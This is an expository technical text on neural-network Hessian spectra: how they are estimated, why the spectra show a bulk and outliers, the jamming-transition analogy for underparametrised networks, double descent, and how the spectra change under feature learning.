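The Hessian of a modern network is too large to store, but one can multiply it by a vector $v$ without ever forming it, because $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $\nabla\mathcal L\cdot v$ with $v$ held fixed. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, built a large-scale estimator on this fact, using a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature:

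1. Draw a random Gaussian vector $v$. On average, it has an equal component along every eigenvector, so no eigenvalue counts more than another.
2. Multiply by $H$ repeatedly and make the resulting vectors orthogonal. After 90 steps, $H$ restricted to their span is a 90-by-90 matrix.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of this small matrix, and weight each by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. These 90 weighted points give the same average as the full spectrum, weighted by $v$, for every polynomial up to degree 179.
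4. Blur each point with a narrow Gaussian and average the curves over several random vectors.

On a network with 15,910 parameters, where the exact density can be computed, the area between the estimated and exact densities was 0.0012. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, running the estimate with one random vector takes about half as long as training the network. The estimate blurs each eigenvalue with a standard deviation of 0.003, so these plots cannot distinguish eigenvalues of exactly zero from eigenvalues of 0.001.

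Papyan's *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) used the same kind of estimator and found that modern image classifiers also have the bulk and outliers seen in the small examples. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum through training and found that large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1 per cent of steps. The infinite-width theorem on the Hessian does not predict these large negative eigenvalues, because it implies that every eigenvalue of the residual part is small.

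Large outliers appeared early in training in networks without batch normalisation but were almost absent in networks with it. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed only how a batch-normalised network computed its normalisation statistics, the outliers returned and training slowed dramatically. The two versions had almost the same largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue alone did not determine training speed.

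### The gradient and the top eigenvectors

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the span of the top $c$ Hessian eigenvectors. For fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on ten-class data, this share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. After about 100 steps, the span of the top ten eigenvectors changed little, while that of the next ten kept rotating.

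The opposite would happen if the Hessian were fixed and the step size small, because the gradient's components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues would shrink first.

In two further tests, Gur-Ari and colleagues changed only the labels. When they labelled MNIST digits as odd or even, they found two large eigenvalues, although the images still formed ten groups. When they shuffled the ten labels at random, the network could still fit them, and ten large eigenvalues remained. The first result shows that the digit groups in the images do not alone determine the number of large eigenvalues. However, if the network had one output per label, the number of outputs changed along with the number of classes, so these tests do not show which of the two matters.

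### What infinite width already explains

Two parts of the pattern do not depend on trained features. The Gauss-Newton part has rank at most $nc$, so it has at least $p-nc$ zero eigenvalues when $p>nc$. The nonzero mean of the activation produces about one outlier per output at initialisation, so the number of outliers can be close to $c$ before the network has learned anything about the classes.

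Bowman and Montúfar computed NTK spectra of untrained networks on batches of 2,000 inputs. The spectra of a small convolutional network on MNIST and a wide softplus network on CIFAR-10 both had a few outliers followed by a long tail. For MNIST they used the kernel of a single output, so the mean-value effect accounts for only one of the outliers in that spectrum. The others must have a different source, such as dominant directions in the images.

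Counting parameters explains only part of the mass near zero. One of the 2016 MNIST networks had ten hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters. With 1,000 images and ten softmax outputs, the rank bound $n(c-1)=9{,}000$ exceeds the number of parameters and so forces no zero eigenvalues, yet Sagun and colleagues describe the trained Hessian as extremely singular. Some eigenvalues are zero because a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image has no effect. Training adds more small eigenvalues because the second derivative of cross-entropy shrinks on every image the network classifies with confidence.

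In infinite-width theory, outliers do not become aligned with the classes during training, because in lazy training the gradients of the outputs stay the same whatever the labels are. Class structure that the initial kernel lacks can appear only if the kernel changes, which a later section covers.

### Gradients that cluster by class

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, attributes the outliers to gradients that are alike within a class. Let $J_i$ be the $c$-by-$p$ Jacobian at input $i$, $\pi_i$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_k$ the label vector of class $k$. The vector $g_{ik}=J_i^\top(\pi_i-e_k)$ is the gradient that input $i$ would have if its label were $k$. For cross-entropy,

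$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^c\pi_{ik}\,g_{ik}\,g_{ik}^\top.$$

The Gauss-Newton part is a weighted second moment of $nc$ vectors. Papyan groups these vectors by true class and hypothetical label $k$, and splits the second moment as in an analysis of variance. The overall mean gives the largest outlier, and the differences between class means give the next $c-1$. The differences between the groups within each class give a cluster of $c(c-1)$ smaller outliers, and the spread within groups gives the main bulk. With ten classes, there are 1, 9 and 90 outliers of the three kinds.

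The split requires balanced classes and cross-entropy loss, but makes no assumptions about the network. It yields outliers if the spread within groups is small compared with the distances between their means. Papyan checks that each component accounts for its feature of the spectrum by subtracting one component at a time from the matrix, and the corresponding feature disappears.

A model that Gur-Ari and colleagues studied shows how training can separate the top $c$ eigenvalues from the rest. It has no hidden layer, and all inputs of a class coincide. Let the $c$ class inputs be orthogonal and of length one. Suppose the network gives the correct class probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. The Hessian then has

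$$c\ \text{eigenvalues equal to}\ \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{c-1},\qquad c(c-2)\ \text{equal to}\ \frac{\varepsilon}{c(c-1)}.$$

With ten classes and uniform predictions, all 90 nonzero eigenvalues are 0.01. When $\varepsilon$ has fallen to 0.1, ten of them are again 0.01 and the other eighty have dropped to 0.0011. The large eigenvalues correspond to shifting probability between the correct class and all the others, and the small ones to shifting it among the wrong classes, which matters little once their probabilities are small.

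In a real network, each layer's gradient is a product of a forward and a backward part, and Papyan finds that the class means also approximately have this form. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, report a related structure in the Hessian of a single layer. Its top eigenvectors had low rank when reshaped into matrices the shape of the layer's weight matrix. They also proved that the Hessian has low-rank structure in wide two-layer networks with random data and random weights, where there are no classes to learn.

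Subtracting components shows which directions the outliers occupy, but not why the gradients cluster. The shuffled labels allow a sharper test of whether the classes explain the number of outliers. If the gradients of images that share only a random label did not cluster, but the ten outliers remained, that explanation would fail. The near absence of outliers under batch normalisation is already hard to reconcile with it, because normalising does not change the classes.

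### Outliers inherited from the inputs

Sagun and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the outliers reflect the covariance of the data. They assumed that the gradient at input $x$, scaled by the square root of the loss's second derivative, is $Tx$ for a fixed matrix $T$, and that the coordinates of $x$ are independent with variance one. The Gauss-Newton part is then a sample covariance matrix with population covariance $TT^\top$. If $TT^\top$ has one eigenvalue $\ell>1$ and all others equal to 1, a theorem of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché gives the same rule as for the outliers of the CK, with $p/n$ in place of $n/m$. For example, with four parameters per input, the threshold is 3, the bulk ends at 9, and a population eigenvalue of 5 produces an outlier at 10. Several well-separated clusters in the data make several population eigenvalues large, so the data would determine the number of outliers.

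The assumption holds for a model that is linear in its inputs. In a simulation of a network without hidden layers, data from a single Gaussian blob gave a bulk with no outliers, and data from two blobs gave one large outlier. The assumption does not hold for a deep network, where the gradient depends on the input in a complicated way that changes during training.

The odd-even experiment counts against the simple version of this explanation, since ten groups of images produced only two outliers. The outliers could instead depend on the covariance of the gradients rather than that of the pixels. This is reasonable, but it makes the data explanation the same as Papyan's, and we again need to explain how training affects the gradients.

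### Depth with balanced data

In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the Hessian spectrum can split when the input covariance has no dominant directions. They study deep linear networks with squared loss, uncorrelated input coordinates of equal variance, and a target matrix with $r$ equal singular values. The initial weights have the target's singular vectors, and in the simplest case all the layers share one nonzero singular value $\mu$.

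The network computes a product of $L+1$ weight matrices. Consider a change to this product that sends one input direction to one output direction:

- If the target uses both directions, a change in any of the layers can produce it. Their contributions add up to an eigenvalue of $(L+1)\mu^{2L}$, and there are $r^2$ such pairs.
- If the target uses only one of them, a single layer can produce the change, either the first or the last. The eigenvalue is $\mu^{2L}$, and there are $(d+c-2r)\,r$ such pairs.
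- If it uses neither, no small change in one layer has any effect, and the eigenvalue is zero.

These are the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part, and the full Hessian approaches the same spectrum as the loss falls to zero.

In a simulation with three weight matrices, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and $r=4$, the nonzero eigenvalues split into 16 large and 72 small ones, and the large ones were about three times the size of the small ones. When Deng and colleagues applied tanh after each layer, this ratio also matched the number of weight matrices in networks with two to seven of them.

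The title overstates the result. The inputs are balanced, but the target uses only some of the available directions, which is also a property of the data. If $r=d=c$, the second group is empty and the split disappears at any depth. The theorem also predicts $r^2$ large eigenvalues, not $r$, and a gap of only $L+1$. Depth is not necessary for the split, since the softmax model above has no hidden layer and still separates $c$ eigenvalues from the rest. At best, the theorem suggests that depth widens a gap that has some other origin. If deepening a network on fixed data did not widen the gap, that would be evidence against even this weaker claim.

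### Symmetry and its breaking

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, raises two main objections to the earlier accounts. First, the mass near zero persists when there are more inputs than parameters, even in the Hessian of the expected loss over unlimited data, where the rank bound gives no constraint. Second, outliers also occur in regression. When the inputs are Gaussian and the target is the sum of their positive parts, the network has one output, but the number of outliers grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, which neither the number of classes nor the number of outputs can explain.

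The proposed alternative starts with the Hessian of a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width $m$, averaged over the random initial weights. Renumbering the neurons in either hidden layer does not change the distribution of the weights, so it does not change the average. Consider the changes to the $m$-by-$m$ matrix between the hidden layers for which every row and column of the change sums to zero. These changes form a space of dimension $(m-1)^2$, and the only quadratic functions on it that are unchanged by every renumbering are multiples of the squared length. The averaged Hessian therefore has one eigenvalue repeated at least $(m-1)^2$ times.

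Arjevani proves that this eigenvalue is at most of order $1/m$. A further argument extends the result from the average to a single random network, showing that all but a vanishing fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues lie near zero with probability tending to 1 as $m$ grows.

The repeated eigenvalue makes up most of the spectrum only when the middle matrix contains most of the parameters. It accounts for 56 per cent of the directions with 784 inputs, ten outputs and $m=1{,}000$, but 20 per cent in the 2017 network with ten classes and layers of 30 neurons.

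This argument predicts the bulk but no outliers. For trained networks, Arjevani compares the Hessian with that of a nearby, more symmetric problem, in which symmetry forces eigenvalues to coincide. Returning to the original problem breaks the symmetry and separates some of these eigenvalues.

One can work out the Hessian spectrum of the 18-parameter network on two blobs exactly. Without the two output biases, 10 of the remaining 16 eigenvalues are zero, and the other six form three equal pairs. Restoring the biases splits the leading pair into the two outliers that Sagun and colleagues saw. The full network has 12 zero eigenvalues, although the expected loss involves infinitely many inputs. For $c$ blobs with random centres, the reference problem uses nearby orthogonal centres instead. It has an eigenvalue of multiplicity $c-1$, which splits into $c-1$ separate outliers when the centres return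 to their original positions.

Of the four explanations, only this one covers regression and very small networks in the same way as classification. Its main weakness is the choice of the symmetric reference problem. This problem is explicit for Gaussian blobs, but photographs have no exact symmetry of this kind, and one could choose a reference after seeing the spectrum. A trained network with the usual bulk and outliers but no symmetric problem close enough to control its eigenvalues would be evidence against the explanation of the outliers. The explanation of the initial bulk would be less convincing if the bulk survived an initialisation that treats the neurons of a layer differently. The rank argument already implies that the bulk would survive this change in a wide network when $p$ is much larger than $nc$.

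## The jamming transition and the Hessian at the limit of fitting

A small enough network cannot fit its training set. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) compare the onset of this failure to jamming, the sudden stiffening of densely packed particles. They use this comparison to derive a bound on the network size at which training can get stuck and to predict the Hessian spectrum at that size.

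### Spheres and ellipses

Consider spheres of radius $R$ that repel each other only when they overlap. Two spheres with centres a distance $r$ apart overlap by $\Delta=2R-r$, and each overlapping pair adds $\Delta^2/2$ to the energy. At low density the spheres can fit without overlapping, so the energy is zero. Above a critical density some overlap is unavoidable, and the packing becomes a disordered solid.

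At the transition all the overlaps tend to zero, so each contact imposes one equation $\Delta=0$ on the positions. Independent equations generally have a solution only if they do not outnumber the degrees of freedom.

A stable packing needs at least as many contacts as degrees of freedom. With fewer, the particles could move without changing any overlap to first order. Touching spheres would then slide sideways past each other, and by Pythagoras' theorem a sideways displacement $s$ increases the distance $r$ between their centers by about $s^2/2r$. The overlaps would shrink and the energy would fall, so the packing would not be stable. Jammed spheres therefore have exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom, a property called isostaticity.

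Packings of ellipses can jam with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom, and physicists call these packings hypostatic. Rotating an ellipse can push it further into its neighbour, so a motion that leaves the overlaps unchanged to first order may still raise the energy.

### Training as packing

For labels $y_i=\pm1$, the quadratic hinge loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\max(0,\Delta_i)^2,\qquad \Delta_i=\epsilon-y_if(x_i).$$

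If $\Delta_i\le0$, the network classifies example $i$ correctly by at least the margin $\epsilon$, and the example contributes nothing to the loss. An unsatisfied example, with $\Delta_i>0$, corresponds to a pair of overlapping particles. The parameters correspond to the particles' positions, and the number of examples per parameter, $n/p$, to the density.

Cross-entropy is more like a long-range force. It never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and the transition is harder to locate. In practice, training with the hinge loss gives similar accuracy. When Geiger and colleagues substituted it for cross-entropy in a strong CIFAR-10 classifier, three runs had test errors between 3.61 and 3.82 per cent, compared with 3.72 per cent for the original.

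Only unsatisfied examples enter the Hessian:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top}_{G}\;\underbrace{-\,\frac1n\sum_{\Delta_i>0}y_i\Delta_i\nabla^2f(x_i)}_{S}.$$

### Why a bad minimum needs enough data

Let $n_\Delta$ be the number of unsatisfied examples and $p_-$ the number of negative eigenvalues of the residual part $S$. For a smooth activation, the argument runs as follows:

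1. At a minimum, $H$ has no negative eigenvalues.
2. The Gauss-Newton part $G$ is a sum of $n_\Delta$ matrices of rank one, so its null space has dimension at least $p-n_\Delta$.
3. If $p_->n_\Delta$, this null space and the negative eigenspace of $S$ have dimensions that add up to more than $p$. They must share a direction $u$, along which $u^\top Hu=u^\top Su<0$. A minimum with positive loss therefore requires $n_\Delta\ge p_-$.
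4. The number $p_-$ is a fixed fraction $C_0$ of $p$.
5. Since $n_\Delta\le n$, a minimum with positive loss requires $C_0p\le n$. No such minimum exists once $p>n/C_0$.

This is linear algebra, apart from the fixed fraction $C_0$. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2018), Spigler, Geiger and colleagues conjecture that this fraction is fixed for typical architectures and data when $n$ and $p$ go to infinity at a fixed ratio. They also assume that $S$ has no finite fraction of zero eigenvalues.

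Here $p$ should count only parameter directions that affect the output. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, which lowers $p$ by one per hidden neuron. In their measurements on well-initialised networks of constant width, this was the only reduction.

The conjecture has exceptions. If every input appears twice with opposite labels and the output is zero everywhere, the terms in $S$ cancel in pairs even though the loss is positive. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also notes that deep networks can have degenerate saddle points, where no Hessian eigenvalue is strictly negative. One example is a tanh network with at least two hidden layers, no biases and all weights equal to zero. Near that point the output is a product of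 at least three small weights, so at the point itself its first and second derivatives vanish and $H=0$, while the loss is $\epsilon^2/2$. The argument therefore depends on gradient descent starting from a sensible initialisation and staying away from such points.

### Half the eigenvalues, and the kinks of ReLU

For ReLU networks of any depth, Geiger and colleagues argue that $C_0=1/2$. Away from its kinks, the output is linear in each layer's weights separately. Reversing the sign of all the output weights flips the sign of every second derivative that does not involve them, and leaves unchanged those that involve one output weight and one other weight. This changes the sign of every eigenvalue of any fixed weighted sum of the matrices $\nabla^2f(x_i)$, so positive and negative eigenvalues should be equally common.

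In $S$, however, the weights in the sum are the errors, which depend on the parameters after training. Geiger and colleagues therefore have to assume that one can average over the errors separately. The spectra they measured support this assumption because they were symmetric for both random data and MNIST. For tanh networks at the transition, the measured fraction was about 0.43.

ReLU also violates the smoothness assumption. The loss has a kink wherever a neuron's input is exactly zero for some training example, and a kink can hold the parameters in place along a direction of negative curvature, as the corner of a V holds a ball. Near the transition, the number of such zero inputs was between $0.19p$ and $0.25p$. If each stabilises one direction, a minimum needs only

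$$n_\Delta\ge\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)p=\frac p4,$$

so the transition must occur at $p\le4n$.

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, acknowledge that nobody can yet compute $C_0$ in advance. This weakens the bound as a prediction, because measuring the constant requires training networks to the transition, which already shows where the transition is. Ruling out bad minima in larger networks also requires the measured fractions to hold at those sizes.

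### The spectrum at the transition

As the loss approaches zero from the underparametrised side, the overlaps $\Delta_i$ vanish. The residual part $S$ is proportional to the overlaps and the loss to their squares, so the eigenvalues of $S$ shrink like $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$. The Gauss-Newton part stays finite, because $n_\Delta$ does not go to zero. At the transition, the Hessian of a hypostatic system should therefore have

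- a spike at zero containing a fraction $1-n_\Delta/p$ of the eigenvalues,
- a gap with no eigenvalues,
- a continuous part above the gap.

At a small positive loss, $S$ broadens the spike by an amount of order $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$.

A random-matrix model gives the same shape. If the gradients of the unsatisfied examples were independent random vectors, the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ would follow a Marchenko-Pastur law with lower edge $(1-\sqrt{n_\Delta/p})^2$, in units of their average. For $n_\Delta=0.75p$ the edge is at 0.018. For $n_\Delta=p$, as in jammed spheres, both the spike and the gap disappear.

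### Tests on random data and digits

Geiger and colleagues first trained networks on random points on a sphere with random labels. They started with a network wide enough to fit all the examples and reduced its width until training failed. With enough training time, the number of parameters at the transition grew in proportion to $n$ for both cross-entropy and the hinge loss. This number hardly depended on the input dimension or the depth, so deeper networks needed about as many parameters to fit random labels as shallower ones.

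They then held the network at about 8,000 parameters and varied $n$, using the hinge loss, ten million training steps and two, three or five hidden layers. Below 2.8 examples per parameter, every example was satisfied by the end of training. Above 2.9, about 0.75 examples per parameter remained unsatisfied. Between these values the networks were still changing when training ended, as one expects near a critical point. Plotting $n_\Delta/p$ against the loss instead of against $n/p$ removed nearly all the scatter and showed a clear jump.

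At the jump, about 6,000 of roughly 23,000 examples fall short of the margin. Most of them are still classified correctly, and the number of misclassified examples rises smoothly from zero.

The bound holds but is loose, since it allows the transition anywhere up to $p=4n$ and the measured value is about $0.35n$. The lazy model in the section on the smallest eigenvalue needs about $n$ parameters, but it has to match every label exactly. Under the hinge loss, an example that exceeds the margin imposes no constraint.

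The measured spectra of ReLU networks had the predicted form. The Gauss-Newton spectrum had a spike, a gap and a continuous part, and the spectra of $S$ from different runs coincided when divided by $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$. About a tenth of the full Hessian's eigenvalues were still negative, either because kinks stabilised those directions or because training had not finished.

Tanh networks have no kinks, so they allow a cleaner test of stability. When one with 2,232 parameters was trained on 11,000 random examples, its Hessian had 11 negative eigenvalues after ten million steps and six after 100 million, all smaller than $4\times10^{-6}$ in absolute value. Since $G$ still had a large null space, $S$ must have had almost no negative curvature on that space, although 43 per cent of the eigenvalues of $S$ were negative. This is hard to reconcile with Pennington and Bahri's assumption that $G$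 and $S$ are freely independent, under which $S$ would normally have some negative curvature on a large null space of $G$.

The MNIST task was to separate odd from even digits using the ten leading principal components of the images. The number of unsatisfied examples again jumped, to about 0.5 per parameter, and depth again made little difference. Fitting the digits took far fewer parameters than fitting random data, and the number needed seemed to grow more slowly than $n$. The linear bound does not account for this effect of structure in the data.

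### Networks that jam like spheres

Geiger and colleagues also measured the distributions of overlaps and gaps near zero. The density of small overlaps is proportional to $\Delta^\theta$, and the density of small gaps, where $\Delta$ is negative, is proportional to $|\Delta|^{-\gamma}$. In sphere packings, these power laws accompany avalanches, in which a small disturbance rearranges many contacts at once. By analogy, a network near the transition might learn in bursts that change many examples from unsatisfied to satisfied, but these measurements do not test that.

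The exponents and the number of contacts differ between systems. However, *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) found that the non-convex perceptron, a network without hidden layers that has to satisfy a negative margin, jams with the same exponents as high-dimensional spheres. Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, obtained these exponents for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron receives a separate part of the input and only the first-layer weights are trainable.

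| System | Contacts or unsatisfied examples per degree of freedom | $\theta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| One hidden layer, separate inputs, isostatic cases | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Fully connected ReLU, random data | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fully connected ReLU, MNIST | 0.5 | not reported | 0.25 |
| Fully connected tanh, random data | at least 0.43 (predicted) | 0.2 | 0.16 |

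Franz and colleagues noted the disagreement with the fully connected networks but did not resolve it. The fixed length of the weight vectors in their models may partly explain it. For the perceptron with a negative margin, this constraint makes $S$ negative definite, as it is for spheres. Even among their own networks, one type was isostatic only above about 1.75 examples per weight.

Gradient descent can fail to fit the data even when solutions exist. In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024) calculated where solutions cease to exist for networks with separate inputs and many hidden neurons. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems that is not fully rigorous. They found that solutions exist up to 2.65 random examples per weight for ReLU and 2.30 for tanh, and that gradient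 descent does not reach these limits. The stability bound concerns where training gets stuck, so a network above the transition may still have parameters that fit the data.

### Fixed data and growing width

In the infinite-width limit, $n$ stays fixed while $p$ grows, so $n/p$ tends to zero and the network moves far away from the transition. The fixed fraction $C_0$ then fails for networks with at least two hidden layers, because the rank bound of Jacot and colleagues limits the fraction of negative eigenvalues to about

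$$\frac{2L}{L-1}\,\frac nm,$$

which tends to zero.

This is consistent with the measurements at the transition. A network with three hidden layers, about 8,000 parameters and as many inputs as neurons per layer has a width of about 52. For such a network, the rank bound forces the negative fraction below one half only if there are fewer than 13 training examples. The transition occurs at about 23,000 examples, where the bound imposes no restriction.

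There are still no bad minima in the infinite-width limit, because the argument needs only $p_->n$. For a smooth activation in lazy training, the earlier estimate gives at least about $m$ negative eigenvalues as long as errors remain, so $p_->n$ once $m$ is well above $n$. But the infinite-width theorems cannot give the value of $C_0$ at the transition, where $n$ and $p$ are comparable.

### The peak in test error

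Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on the odd-even MNIST task and varied their size $p$. As $p$ increased, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the transition, and then fell slowly, a pattern now known as double descent. The peaks for three training-set sizes lined up when plotted against $p$ divided by its value at the transition. Stopping each run at its lowest test error removed the peak, so overfitting during training causes it.

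Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explain the peak by the size of the network's output. Let $p^*$ be the number of parameters at the transition. Just above it, a network whose output has a fixed size can fit the data only with a small margin, roughly proportional to $p-p^*$. The hinge loss demands the full margin $\epsilon$, so training has to enlarge the output until

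$$\|f\|\propto\frac1{p-p^*}.$$

Halving the distance to the transition doubles the norm of the network's output. As the norm grows, so do the random differences between trained networks, which displace the decision boundary. The measured norms were consistent with this scaling up to a cutoff that depended on training time. Early stopping, weight decay and the noise of stochastic gradient descent all remove the divergence of the norm at the transition.

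Well above the transition, the NTK explains why the test error improves slowly. For fixed depth, $p$ grows like $m^2$, and the NTK at initialisation fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt m$, or $p^{-1/4}$. Its change during training is smaller, of order $1/m$. The trained output therefore also fluctuates by order $p^{-1/4}$. If the average decision boundary is nearly optimal, small displacements of it increase the test error quadratically, so the excess error falls like $p^{-1/2}$. Sixteen times as many parameters should halve the fluctuations and reduce the excess error to a quarter.

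Networks trained on 10,000 digits roughly followed this prediction. With the exponent left free, the excess error fell like $p^{-0.42}$. This is a weak test of the exponent because the fitted curve for the test error also contains a large correction of order $p^{-3/4}$, which cancels about three quarters of the leading term at 10,000 parameters. Averaging the outputs of several networks tests the mechanism more directly. The mean output of 20 independently trained networks had nearly constant test error at all sizes above the transition, as expected if random fluctuations cause most of the excess.

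The same approach worked for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the transition occurred at 24 to 28 channels per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels reached accuracies of about 67 to 72 per cent, and the best wide networks reached about 77.5 per cent. Averaging 20 networks with 64 channels each gave 80.7 per cent. Together, these 20 networks have about a twentieth as many weights between convolutional layers as one network with 1,280 channels.

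### A phase diagram in width and output scale

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart mapped the transition for different sizes of the initial gradients. They trained

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\big(\tilde f_\theta(x)-\tilde f_{\theta_0}(x)\big),$$

where $\tilde f$ is a network in the NTK parametrisation and $\theta_0$ its initial parameters. A large $\alpha$ produces lazy training and a small $\alpha$ feature learning. The networks had two hidden layers and learned two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images, reduced to 10 and 30 principal components.

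In the plane of $m$ and $\sqrt m\,\alpha$, the jamming transition is a line that separates narrow networks, whose loss stays positive, from wide ones, whose loss reaches zero. Its position depends on training time and on $\alpha$. It tends to lie at smaller widths where the averaged network generalises better, which fits the intuition that an easier rule takes fewer parameters. On the wide side, the crossover between lazy training and feature learning is gradual and, for large widths, lies at a nearly constant value of $\sqrt m\,\alpha$. The test-error peak appeared at all three output scales examined in detail, and averaging 20 networks removed it each time.

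## What happens to the spectrum when the kernel changes during training

In the feature-learning region of the phase diagram, the NTK changes during training, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine how fast the network learns. A linear network with a single training input shows how much the kernel can change and how that change depends on width.

### A kernel that moves at every width

Take one hidden layer of $m$ neurons with the identity as activation, the input $x=1$ and the target $y=1$. In the NTK parametrisation, with input weights $a$ and output weights $b$, the output is $f=a\cdot b/\sqrt m$ and the NTK is a single number, $K=(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2)/m$, which starts near 2. Suppose the output starts at zero. With error $r=f-y$, gradient flow gives

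$$\dot f=-Kr,\qquad \dot K=-\frac4m\,fr.$$

Dividing one equation by the other shows that $K^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant. By the time the network fits its target, $K$ has risen from 2 to $\sqrt{4+4/m}$. For 1,000 neurons this is 2.001, so training is lazy, meaning that the kernel barely changes.

Dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ and multiplying the learning rate by $m$ gives the feature-learning limit. If $K$ includes the larger learning rate, the factor $1/m$ disappears from the second equation. Then $K^2-4f^2$ stays constant, and $K$ rises to $\sqrt8\approx2.83$ at every width. Each weight moves by an amount of order 1, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ before.

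In deeper networks, the maximal update parametrisation (μP) has the same effect. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, it is the only parametrisation in which training changes every neuron's activation by an amount that stays of order 1 as the width grows.

### The Hessian in the feature-learning limit

As the first section mentioned, this rescaling multiplies the residual part $S$ of the Hessian by $\sqrt m$ relative to the Gauss-Newton part $G$. Jacot and colleagues derive this from the number of derivatives in each part. $G$ contains a product of two first derivatives and $S$ one second derivative, so dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ turns the Hessian into $G/m+S/\sqrt m$. The larger learning rate has the effect of multiplying the whole Hessian by $m$, which gives

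$$G+\sqrt m\,S.$$

When the kernel changes during training, the residual part of the Hessian is no longer a small perturbation. Its largest eigenvalue, which vanishes in the lazy limit, is of order 1, and the sum of its squared eigenvalues grows like $m$.

In the linear network, $S$ has $m$ eigenvalues equal to $r/\sqrt m$ and $m$ equal to $-r/\sqrt m$. The rescaling changes these to $\pm r$, which is $\pm1$ at the start. The two parts of the Hessian also stop being orthogonal. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the start is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, while the NTK alone would give 2. In the NTK parametrisation with 1,000 neurons, it is 2.0005.

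For general networks, Jacot and colleagues described only the first two moments, and only at initialisation. They conjecture that their theorem still holds when all the widths grow together. If it does, $\operatorname{Tr}(H^2)/m$ tends to $\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\Upsilon_{ij}$ for squared loss. They suggest that a residual part with a much larger Frobenius norm than the Gauss-Newton part may characterise feature learning.

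The NTK still matters when the norm is large. Most of the norm comes from many moderate eigenvalues, and with squared loss they all shrink to zero as the errors do. At the end of training, the Hessian in the example again has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to the NTK. But the NTK is now 2.83, a value that can't be predicted from the initial kernel alone.

### Outliers and heavy tails after training

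Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 on 1,000 inputs from a sphere in 800 dimensions, with labels generated by a single neuron. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, for 300 passes through the data. After training, the bulks of the CK and NTK spectra were longer than at initialisation, and both matrices had large new outliers. The first two eigenvectors of the trained CK accounted for 96 per cent of the variance of the labels, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected from two random directions among 1,000.

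Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, showed that how the spectrum changes depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. They trained a tanh network with one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons in four ways, starting from the same initial weights each time. The training data had 2,000 inputs, each with 1,000 dimensions, and the target depended mainly on one direction in the input space.

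| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectra after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | unchanged bulk |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged bulk |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |
| Lazy model, for comparison | – | 0.319 | fixed kernel |

A heavy-tailed spectrum has a density that falls off gradually, roughly like a power law, where the initial bulk had a sharp edge. Only the two networks whose spectra changed outperformed the lazy model. The other two did worse, so a network's eigenvalue histogram can stay the same even when its predictions differ from the lazy model's.

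The outlier appeared abruptly as the learning rate increased. Wang and colleagues trained the network to the same low loss at learning rates between about 4 and 12. Below a threshold, the largest eigenvalues of the weight matrix and the conjugate kernel (CK) stayed at the edge of the bulk. Above it, they separated from the bulk, and their eigenvectors aligned with the target's direction and with the labels.

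Heavy tails correlate with accuracy in large pretrained networks. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) derives a measure of model quality from the weights to explain this correlation. But Wang and colleagues found counterexamples. Drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution gives the CK a heavy tail before any training. They also trained a network until its weight spectrum was heavy-tailed, yet the network predicted worse than a constant would.

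In their experiments, the important factor was whether the tail contained the directions that the target depended on. For a target that depended on five directions, the top 100 eigenvectors of the weights aligned with those directions much more closely after training with Adam than after training with gradient descent.

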